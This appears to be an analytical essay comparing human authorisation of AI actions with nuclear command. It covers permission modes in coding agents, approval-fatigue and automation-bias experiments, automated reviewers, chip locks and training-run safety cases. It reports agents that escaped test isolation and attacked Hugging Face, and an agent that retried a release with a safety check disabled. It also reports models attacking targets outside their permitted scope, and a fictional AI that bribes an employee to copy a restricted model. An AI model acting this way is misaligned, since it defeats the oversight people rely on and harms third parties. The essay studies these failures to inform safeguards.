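In the United States, fewer people have authority over nuclear weapons at each step closer to their use, and only the president can give the order. Authority over AI tends to spread to more people. A few companies can afford to train the most capable models, but after release millions of customers can connect them to other systems, and the AI agent itself often takes the final step.

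A company's internal use of AI has no close nuclear equivalent, because a warhead in storage does not help to design the next one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes the risk at this stage as an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight a company's AI research needs and how much it gets. It counts something as oversight only if people understand the work and can use that understanding to control it. Giving more of the research to AI could widen the gap, because staff would have more work to check and would understand less of it. It could also narrow the gap, because AI can help with the checking.

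*Humanity in the Age of AI*, a sceptical paper from December 2025, argued that no leading model had ever proposed, tested or deployed a new kind of architecture that its creators had not supplied, and that people still defined what these systems searched for. That claim covers only systems up to 2025. It also does little to settle whether people must authorise each step towards a catastrophe, because a company could supply every major idea and still fail to check what its systems do with them.

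### Approving a goal or an effect

Unlike a launch order, an instruction to an AI agent lets the agent choose how to carry it out. An agent told to reduce a hospital's electricity bill could find a cheaper supplier or switch off a freezer full of vaccines.

Optimists can reply that people have always handed goals to others, such as employees and generals, and have learned to limit what those others can do. An agent that can read the bills but has no access to the freezer cannot switch it off. Engineers call this the principle of least privilege, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend it. It works well when the danger lies in a particular action, but less well when harmless actions add up to something harmful. In discussing misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe an attacker who might trick a company's employee by having an AI system look through social media profiles and write a friendly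 email. Neither step is malicious by itself, so a supervisor who approved each one separately could miss the attack.

### When the system can affect the person who decides

Unlike a warhead, which cannot talk to the president or unlock itself, an AI system might persuade its supervisor, choose what the supervisor sees, or break through the controls without permission. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

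Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that persuasion will be a serious problem. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. That prediction could hold even if AI became much better than people at persuasion in general. A supervisor might approve something dangerous without acting against her own interests, for example because she expects a bonus for finishing the project on time or believes a misleading report.

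The better response to this difference is a lock that the AI system cannot reach. If a bank vault has a timer that the guards can't override, charming the guards won't open it. But an AI system that is good at finding software flaws would threaten any lock that depends on software, and Swoboda and colleagues expect a superintelligent system to hack into facilities that nobody meant it to enter.

### Many hands

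Nine states have nuclear weapons. Suppose that each has an independent 1% chance of authorising a disaster over some period. The chance that none of them does is 0.99⁹, or about 91%. If more holders each have the same 1% chance, the odds quickly get worse:

| Holders | Chance that none authorises a disaster |
|---|---|
| 9 | 91% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

To get back to 91% with a thousand holders, each would have to be about 110 times less likely to authorise one.

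Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about AI, makes a similar comparison in the text of a talk on why experts disagree about the danger. He argues that a world with fewer than ten nuclear powers can perhaps avoid using the weapons, but that a world with thousands of rogue nuclear actors could not. He notes that Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, thought there was a very simple way to make a nuclear weapon. The scarcity of fissile material may be what prevents people from trying. Nielsen fears that superhuman AI would remove such bottlenecks by giving small groups the expertise to make, for example, an engineered virus. In that case a person would have authorised the disaster, so the AI system would not need to disobey anyone.

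Developers can train their models to refuse harmful requests, but people who have a model's weights can undo much of that training. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to make an openly available model much more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus.

The number of holders depends on the stage. Few organisations can train the most capable systems, partly because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Many more can run a published model, and anyone with an account can give instructions to a commercial agent. A 1% risk would be far too high an estimate for an ordinary user asking for help with a tax return, so the figures apply only to people with access to something that could cause a disaster.

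Later safeguards can make up for a large number of holders. Suppose the police, the firms that make DNA to order and others would stop 99 of every 100 disasters that someone authorises. Each holder's risk of causing a disaster then falls from 1% to 0.01%, and the chance that a thousand holders cause none rises to 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. Nielsen considers this kind of defence the sceptics' best reply, though he doubts it will keep working in the medium term. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer it to restrictions on the models.

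Treating the holders' risks as independent is also an exaggeration. If all thousand holders ran copies of the same model and the only danger was a fault in it, they would mostly be safe or unsafe together. If their outcomes were perfectly correlated, the chance of no disaster would be 99% however many holders there were, but a disaster would begin in many places at once.

### Too many approvals

The two cases also differ in the number of decisions. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents that each take 500 actions a day. Spending ten seconds approving each action would take nearly 1,400 hours a day. That would require about 174 people working eight-hour shifts, and few of them would read carefully for the whole shift.

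Supporters and critics of the checkpoints argument largely agree that human approval of every AI action is hard to sustain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a human in the loop the strongest and slowest form of control, and says it turns into rubber-stamping as the volume of actions rises. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a system requiring approval for every action either reduces that approval to a formality or loses out to a less safe competitor. They recommend other forms of oversight, such as regular audits, monitoring that alerts a person to unusual activity, and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a set limit.

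In nuclear command, duty officers already sort decisions this way, dismissing nearly all alarms before they reach the president. They can do this because they have separate sensors to compare. With AI agents, another AI system would probably have to do much of the sorting, and the person at the top would see only what it passed on.

Human oversight also depends on alerting a person in time to intervene. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work on fast-moving agents, and that some actions may be impossible to undo. A person who monitors an agent without approving each action therefore adds little protection if the agent can send money or delete files in less than a second, unless engineers build in a delay.

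Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, add that small failures accumulate. A human supervisor will sometimes miss a problem, and an off switch will sometimes fail. If oversight had a constant 0.1% chance of failing catastrophically each year, it would have a 90% chance of lasting a century and a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. They ask whether humanity will survive for thousands of years, a very demanding test that nuclear deterrence would probably fail too.

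### Copies, chips and power stations

An AI system might be hard to stop because people, or perhaps the system itself, can copy the file that contains its weights. Schmidt's film plot is a fair description of the problem. A developer that has published the weights cannot recall them, just as Robert Morris could not recall his worm.

The reply from Richards and colleagues is strongest here. A model stored on a disk is as inert as a warhead in storage. It needs a computer to run, and a very capable model may need many specialised chips, a lot of electricity and someone to replace failed parts. Data centres are large, expensive buildings whose owners have to pay for the electricity. People also still run the factories that make the chips, so a system that killed everyone today would soon stop working. This is why the RAND researchers included the ability to survive without human maintenance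 among their four requirements for extinction.

But an AI system could need people without obeying them, just as a landowner can depend entirely on the people who work his fields and still give them orders. It could pay for electricity with money it had earned or stolen, and the workers at the power station might not know who the customer was. It would also need only some of the world's eight billion people. Its dependence would give it a reason to preserve humanity only if it planned ahead sensibly. A system that misjudged how much it relied on people could do terrible damage before it broke down.

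Sudden extinction is therefore less likely while AI depends on human industry. That dependence offers less protection against a loss of control, and it weakens as companies automate mines, factories and repairs. Richards and colleagues count each step of that automation as a further checkpoint, but the company taking the step would see it as a way to save money.

### From an opportunity to a refusal

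The checkpoints argument moves from people having an opportunity to intervene to people being able to prevent the catastrophe. To get from one to the other, they must recognise the danger, agree to act and still be obeyed. If each of these has an 80% chance of happening, given the ones before it, the chance of all three is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51,

so even a fairly competent society would waste about half its opportunities. Further checkpoints help less than one might expect, because people who failed to recognise the danger at the first may well miss it at the second for the same reason.

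Swoboda and colleagues consider the decision to build a dangerous system the most promising checkpoint, but doubt that people would know they were making it. New models have shown abilities their developers did not predict, and the tools for explaining how a model works can give plausible but wrong explanations. A manager who approves a training run may think the decision is about next year's product, whereas a president who receives a false warning at least knows that the decision is about nuclear war.

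Agreement is difficult for a different reason. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause for six months, and none of the leading developers did. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that developers are unlikely to act responsibly when more is at stake. This seems too pessimistic, since people often respond to accidents after ignoring letters, and some developers did pause part of their own work after the incidents of 2026. But each company was deciding only about its own systems, which is much easier than agreeing to a pause that binds its rivals.

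Cappelen and colleagues think an accident may be the most likely route to a worldwide ban, provided that it is serious, clearly the fault of an AI system and hard to blame on a fixable feature. They add that a safety measure could, by preventing a moderate accident, remove the warning that would have led to a ban. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, because a given accident might cause harm without changing anyone's mind. They also describe points of no return, after which people rely on AI so heavily in their work and private lives that they can hardly resist developing it further.

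The last requirement is being obeyed, and Swoboda and colleagues are most confident that the argument fails here. They expect a superintelligent system to get resources by trading on financial markets, manipulate public opinion, make backups of itself and become so entangled with power grids and communications that switching it off would do great damage. However, much of this follows from their definition of superintelligence, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. Those domains include planning, hacking and persuasion, so such a system would by definition be extremely good at overcoming human resistance.

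This is a fair reply to Richards and colleagues, who were discussing superintelligence. It is much weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor, who deny that AI will be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people working with AI. The definition also concerns thinking, and good plans still take time and equipment to carry out. Real systems may be excellent at hacking and poor at running a power station, so people could have years in which some of the later checkpoints still work.

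AI systems may not need to be superintelligent to defeat people, just as a country doesn't need to be cleverer than its neighbour to defeat it. Cappelen and colleagues describe a future in which millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities control large parts of the economy and of the world's weapons.

Cappelen and colleagues also show how much an estimate of the overall risk depends on the reliability of each safeguard. They list four, any one of which would be enough to prevent disaster: AI may hit a technical limit, people may ban further development, powerful systems may not aim to destroy humanity, or people may be able to detect and disable those that do. If each has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of disaster is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. At 90% each it is 0.01%, and at 10% each it is 66%. These are not estimates of extinction, because their definition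 of disaster includes people surviving without the ability to make meaningful choices. The range suggests that the number of safeguards or checkpoints alone is a very poor guide to the risk.

### Catastrophes that nobody authorises

The checkpoints argument works best when there is a recognisable step to refuse. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a route to catastrophe without such a step, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, politics and culture. Governments and companies now have to take some account of people because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over those roles, that pressure weakens, even if every system does exactly what its owner asks. *Alignment is not all you need* argues that once AI produces all the wealth, people have no leverage to make anyone treat them well.

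*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) extends this kind of story to human extinction. It defines "omnicide" as the killing of all or almost all humans, and classifies the ways it might happen by who, if anyone, intended to kill. It gives one story for each of five categories, and what people authorise differs a good deal between the stories.

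| Who intends to kill | What happens | What people authorise |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Solar panels and other infrastructure for machines replace farms until most people starve | Legal rights and jobs for robots, and the new uses of land |
| States | Drone fleets turn border clashes into a world war | Automatic rules for retaliation, written in advance |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen | The release |
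| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse in simulated worlds and then attack | The attack |
| An AI system | It obtains a more capable system, and together they take over | The sale and limited use of AI systems |

The categories cover every possible case, because either someone intended to kill or nobody did. Critch and Tsimerman offer their fictional stories as possibilities, not forecasts. The details of the first story are the hardest to believe. In it, humanoid robots become common in 2027 and win rights in many countries within a few years, and governments then let farming disappear while their citizens go hungry. People would surely try to stop this long before the end, but by the time they protest in the story, robots outnumber them and they have almost no political or economic power.

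The fifth story bears most directly on human authorisation, because it begins with a strict requirement for it. People are so worried about highly capable AI that a strong taboo develops against letting it affect anyone without that person's consent. Such systems are allowed only to suggest actions for people to approve, or to act freely inside closed facilities. But companies that follow their AI system's suggestions do better than companies whose managers still think for themselves, so employees end up carrying out instructions they no longer question, even though human approval is still required. Eventually a less capable system, which was exempt from the rule because people thought it had no goals of its own, bribes and frightens an employee into copying one of the restricted systems for it.

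Narayanan and Kapoor would expect companies to notice earlier that poorly controlled AI is bad for business, and they predict that more and more human jobs will consist of controlling AI. This is reasonable where mistakes hurt the firm that makes them. It is less reassuring about gradual disempowerment, in which each firm's systems may work well and the harm comes from what all the firms do together.

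Refrigerants damaged the ozone layer in a similar way, and governments acted once chemists had explained the cause. Gradual disempowerment has been explained before most of the damage has happened, which is an advantage. But refrigerants did not reduce anyone's ability to vote, strike or legislate against them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people who wait for clear evidence that they are losing influence will have less of it left to respond with.

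## What happens when people are asked to approve an AI system's actions?

Coding agents provide some early evidence on whether people would use their chances to refuse. These agents, which write and change software on a programmer's computer, can ask for permission many times a day, and the companies that sell them record the replies. Programming is also the most common use of agents so far. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that programming accounts for nearly half of the actions agents take through its public service.

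### How an agent asks for permission

Anthropic's coding agent is called Claude Code. In manual mode it stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and the user sees the proposed command and can allow or refuse it. The user can also choose a mode that asks less often. Anthropic's documentation describes these:

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking the user |
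|---|---|
| Manual | Mostly read and search files |
| Accept edits | Also edit, move and delete files in the folder it is working in |
| Plan | Explore and write a plan, but usually not edit files until the user approves it |
| Auto | Most things that a second AI model does not block |
| Don't ask | Only what the user has approved in advance; the program refuses everything else |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything |

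The user is in the loop in manual mode and at best on the loop in bypass mode. In auto mode, the user delegates approval to a machine. "Don't ask" mode blocks actions that nobody has approved, whereas bypass mode lets them run.

In manual mode, the agent cannot bypass the approval requirement, but the user can remove it with a few keystrokes. In recent versions, some approval requests include an option that approves the command and switches to auto mode at the same time.

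OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the network. It can do routine work there without asking. According to OpenAI's documentation, it needs approval to go further, for example to edit a file outside the permitted folders or visit a new website. The user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session.

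OpenAI and Anthropic now offer settings that decide most approval requests without asking the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI system in which a separate agent reviews requests to leave the sandbox. Sessions that use it stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval, and the reviewing agent approves about 99% of the requests it reviews. Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team customers in August 2026. By late November, it was the default for ordinary interactive sessions on every plan.

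### How often people say yes

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93% and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and it published the higher one to explain why it was replacing the requests.

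A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The comparison with plans is more informative. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. They may often do so because the plan is poor rather than dangerous, and rejecting it is easy because the agent just keeps planning, but they are clearly reading it. People seem more willing to judge what an agent is trying to do than to check each command it uses, so they may miss a danger that lies in a single command.

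Many users also arrange not to receive approval requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance. Nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which turns off almost all requests.

People become more permissive with experience. In the autonomy study, which covered a period when manual approval was still the default, new users let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

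Anthropic interprets this as a change in supervision, from approving each step (being "in the loop") to watching for trouble (being "on the loop"). That is a reasonable reading, but the interruptions are weak evidence that people are watching for danger. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by interruptions because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). None of the five most common reasons was that the agent was about to do something harmful, though some of the corrections may have prevented harm.

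Watching also becomes harder as the work gets longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch a screen for 45 minutes in case they need to intervene.

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. This helps when the agent is unsure what the user wants, but not when it is confident and wrong.

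Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions that agents took through its public service. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures are more reassuring than the ones for Claude Code, but an AI model made the classifications, mostly without seeing what happened before or after each action. Human involvement was less common for the most complex tasks (67% of actions) than for the simplest (87%).

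### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

To find out whether people notice danger, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was about. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The program never ran the command, even if the tester approved it.

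The testers refused the dangerous commands 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Given the same commands, auto mode's reviewing model blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

The software records an approval whenever a tester clicks "yes", even if the tester is clicking for the fifty-first time and only means to dismiss the message without reading it. That click is hardly the deliberate decision that authorisation requires.

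The study may exaggerate the problem. The testers worked in an environment built for the experiment and had nothing of their own to lose. Programmers might read more carefully when their employer's database is at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. Even so, the difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these objections to explain easily, and the decline over a session is what we would expect from approval fatigue.

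The testers would have added little as a second check. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%, compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked, or about 15%. If their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about the same share of each group. The commands that auto mode missed were also harder for people to catch, just as a convincing false missile warning could mislead several officers.

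Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is less convincing. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their mode, and people who approve manually may be doing riskier work. The sample also leaves out harmful sessions that the systems missed.

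### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, differs from fatigue because it can affect someone who is paying attention. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested it on a national-security task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. The volunteers used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, they identified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each.

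After most answers, the volunteers received advice that was right or wrong at random, and they could then change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. Volunteers who knew least about AI changed their answer after 20% of the AI's suggestions, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this.

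Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, though. In practice, the volunteers got an average of 2.65 aircraft right out of five, barely better than guessing. Someone that bad at a task has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser, so the experiment is better evidence about whom people listen to than about how often they trust a machine too much.

In a later study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were of similar age and had been to university. They looked only at the easier rounds, where a volunteer could check the AI's advice against the picture. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of these rounds, and cadets in 3.9%. When the researchers counted only rounds in which the AI was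 wrong and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the figures were about 18% and 8%.

The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality, changing their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing. The comparable public sample made almost no distinction. This is encouraging for anyone who wants trained people to supervise AI, but Kahn and colleagues can't show that the training caused the difference, because West Point also selects its students and the public had taken the survey three years earlier. An aircraft quiz is also much easier to check than most of what an AI agent does.

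Both groups failed to take correct advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed bad advice. Some volunteers may simply have been confident in their first answer. The researchers call rejecting good advice from a machine algorithm aversion, and it can be just as deadly as following bad advice. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. In 2003 errors in the automated identification system of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Telling operators to trust machines less would help prevent accidents like those involving the Patriots but make one like the Vincennes shootdown more likely.

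In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave too little weight to AI predictions, mainly because they overrated their own judgement, yet also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best arrangement they found let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones. That makes sense for fact-checking, where errors usually do limited harm, but it is less suitable where one confident mistake could be disastrous, as with the realistic false attack warning of 1979.

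Making the machine more accurate may make this worse. An earlier review, cited in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), found that people made more automation-bias errors with systems that were consistently accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. This supports the worry that better warning software would leave nuclear officers less ready to doubt it. Kahn and colleagues also examined accidents involving Tesla's autopilot, airliners and air defences. They think training and better design can reduce automation bias, but warn that the bias can lead even knowledgeable people into obvious errors.

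### Putting a machine in the approver's place

If people are poor at approving commands, another AI system could do it for them. In auto mode, the reviewing model receives the user's request and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic's engineers removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision.

In Anthropic's early tests, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. In most of the misses the engineers examined, it identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Human supervisors have the same difficulty deciding which actions the approval of a goal covers.

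Apollo Research, an outside company that tests AI systems for safety, also found weaknesses in the reviewer by attacking it with invented harmful actions. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo designed these attacks to defeat the reviewer, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower. The reviewer is also normally a Claude model itself, so it might share a blind spot with the agent it reviews.

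A person still has some part in the process. If the automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic also recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to systems in use. That safeguard is a rule that people have to choose to follow, and users who have stopped reading approval requests are the most likely to ignore it.

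### A million actions a day

Suppose that a company's agents take a million actions a day, that one in 10,000 is harmful, and that a reviewer catches 99% of the harmful ones. The number that get through is

1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 1 per day.

An excellent reviewer would therefore miss 365 harmful actions a year. The two catch rates from Anthropic's experiment give much higher totals, although nobody knows whether those rates would hold for other kinds of harm:

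| Share of harmful actions caught | Missed each day | Missed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 365 |
| 89%, auto mode's rate | 11 | About 4,000 |
| 13.6%, the testers' rate | 86 | About 31,500 |

To miss only one a year, the reviewer would have to catch 99.997% of them.

False alarms add to the difficulty. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4%. At that rate, a million actions a day would produce about 4,000 false alarms. Even if the reviewer also caught 99 of the 100 harmful actions, only about one alarm in 41 would be real. A person sorting through them would soon learn to expect a false alarm, and would then be in the same position as the testers.

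If two independent reviewers each caught 99% of harmful actions, one such action would get through every hundred days. But the testers and auto mode made some of the same mistakes, which suggests that the real benefit would be smaller.

American nuclear warning officers held about seven routine conferences a day in 1979 and early 1980, a far lighter load than that of people asked to approve an AI system's actions. The officers had time to examine each alarm, and they did not have to approve every soldier's movements.

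The calculation doesn't measure how bad the missed actions are. Most might be as minor as deleting the wrong file, and people could often undo them. The calculation matters most where one action is enough to cause a disaster. In those cases, the sensible response is to give agents no way to take that action, because no reviewer will catch every attempt.

### When agents exceeded their authority

Anthropic's log of its own agents' misbehaviour contains small examples of two different failures. In one, an agent acted on a vague instruction without asking what it covered. A user had asked it to clean up old branches, which are separate versions of a project, and it tried to delete the shared copies, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine. In the other, an agent ignored an existing limit. After a safety check stopped it from releasing some software, it tried again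 with the check turned off.

A much larger failure of the second kind happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated. According to METR's August investigation, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned channel, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They broke into the company's systems, although OpenAI had only authorised them to take a test. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, so the attack didn't require any intent to harm people.

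A permission request might not have helped, because nobody expected the agents to be able to reach Hugging Face. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, when it moved to contain them.

Human error played a larger part in three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that two Claude models and an unreleased one broke into real organisations during tests dating back to April. A hacking test authorises a model to attack the targets set up for it, but people had misconfigured these tests. The models still carried out the break-ins, but not every such case can fairly be described as a machine defying its instructions, because some of the limits on what they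 could attack were missing.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, are better evidence about what agents do when a boundary is in place. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were simulated and harmed nobody, and OpenAI's protections against hacking were switched off, so the rates don't apply to the product customers use. They do suggest that a more capable model is not necessarily better at staying within its instructions.

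These cases are evidence against the idea that an agent will do only what someone has authorised, but they are much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents broke into computer systems, but they were far from controlling the factories or weapons that the RAND researchers considered necessary, and people stopped or contained the real incidents. People were able to do this at Hugging Face even though OpenAI took a week to trace the attack to its own agents. A week's delay would be far more dangerous if an agent had helped to release something that could keep spreading by itself.

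## Could authorisation be made a firm requirement for advanced AI?

Approval requests might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, so a firmer requirement would have to apply earlier, when a developer decides whether to train a powerful model, continue training it or release it. Developers make few such decisions, and people can take weeks over each one. Governments restrict nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material, fitting locks, requiring two people to act together, admitting inspectors and signing treaties. Each of these measures has a possible counterpart in AI.

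### Chips in place of uranium

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large and expensive plants can make. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI. Training a leading model takes many of them, and only a few companies can make them, so a government that controls their sale can influence who trains such models.

The United States has restricted exports of these chips to China since 2022. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened the controls, for example by allowing exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The controls also govern only who can buy chips, so an American developer that already owns a hundred thousand of them needs no further permission to start training.

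Each bomb needs its own uranium, but the same chips can train many models, and anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it elsewhere. Chips also have many ordinary uses, so a large order is much less suspicious than a secret enrichment plant.

The number of chips needed for a given ability also keeps falling. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect that better algorithms, better hardware and training spread across many sites will eventually make large data centres unnecessary for going beyond the current frontier. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and the number halves every year, which is an invented rate. After *n* years it takes

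100,000 / 2ⁿ chips,

or about 3,100 after five years and 98 after ten. A regulator can watch one enormous building but not every office with a hundred chips.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the most advanced work may still need large clusters, which are fairly easy to monitor. That helps with monitoring the leading developer, but the danger depends on a model's capabilities, and other developers could later reach the same capabilities with fewer chips. Better designs have also reduced the uranium needed for a bomb, but physics sets a minimum amount.

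### A lock on the chip

Manufacturers could also build a lock into each chip, similar to the coded locks on nuclear weapons. The owner would need a licence, a short coded message that permits that particular chip to do a set amount of computing. The chip's built-in software would check the regulator's digital signature on the licence, count down the permitted amount and stop the chip at zero. The owner would then have to apply for another licence.

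In a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers argued that many AI chips already have many of the features such a scheme needs, but that manufacturers would have to make those features harder to tamper with. No leading developer has said that it trains models under such a lock.

A lock that counts computing steps can't show what the steps are for. A company could get a licence to model proteins and train an agent instead, unless the regulator also checked the work. Chips already sold would stay unlocked, and a hostile government could spend years studying a locked one in a laboratory. The always/never dilemma applies here too, because a fault at the licensing office might stop chips that hospitals and banks rely on. Locking only the largest clusters would reduce that risk but leave smaller clusters unlocked.

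As an encouraging precedent, Rendall and colleagues mention that the United States shared information about its nuclear locks with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. They expect governments to share methods of controlling AI for a similar reason, since no country benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligent system. Chip locks are a harder case because the country that issued the licences could use them to cripple a rival's industry.

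### Two signatures on a training run

OpenAI has begun to adopt a version of the two-person rule that needs no new hardware. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

Ideally, these documents would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI treats safety cases as an aspiration and admits that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

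Before a training run is approved under OpenAI's guidelines, as summarised in Chinese by 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a second person looks for flaws in the safety argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training stops automatically. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

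Like a launch key, the veto lets one person block the action by refusing. But launch keys are wired to the missile, whereas a veto works only if colleagues respect it, and all the reviewers work for a company that wants the model. The automatic stop is closer to enforcement because training halts if people do nothing, whereas a missile on alert stays ready. However, OpenAI could still change the software that stops training.

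Even an automatic stop can be slow compared with how fast agents act. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes an earlier rule under which OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If a company's agents took a million actions a day, they would take about 42,000 in that hour, though only some would be part of the suspect activity.

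OpenAI has also introduced a physical barrier. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training clusters with no live internet access, which the company tests by having its strongest models try to break out. A model must also pass a safety review before employees can use it for practical work, and another before customers can use it. An internal advisory group and a board committee may examine these decisions, but no government has to agree to them.

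METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve company policies on the risks of advanced models. A company can change a policy that it wrote itself. In August 2026 OpenAI admitted that its rules were out of date and began replacing them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The new rules may well be stricter, but a company under pressure could loosen its rules in the same way.

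### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that a supervisor can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, ignore their output and stop them. This mostly puts a person on the loop, able to intervene but not required to approve each decision. The article is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

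These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

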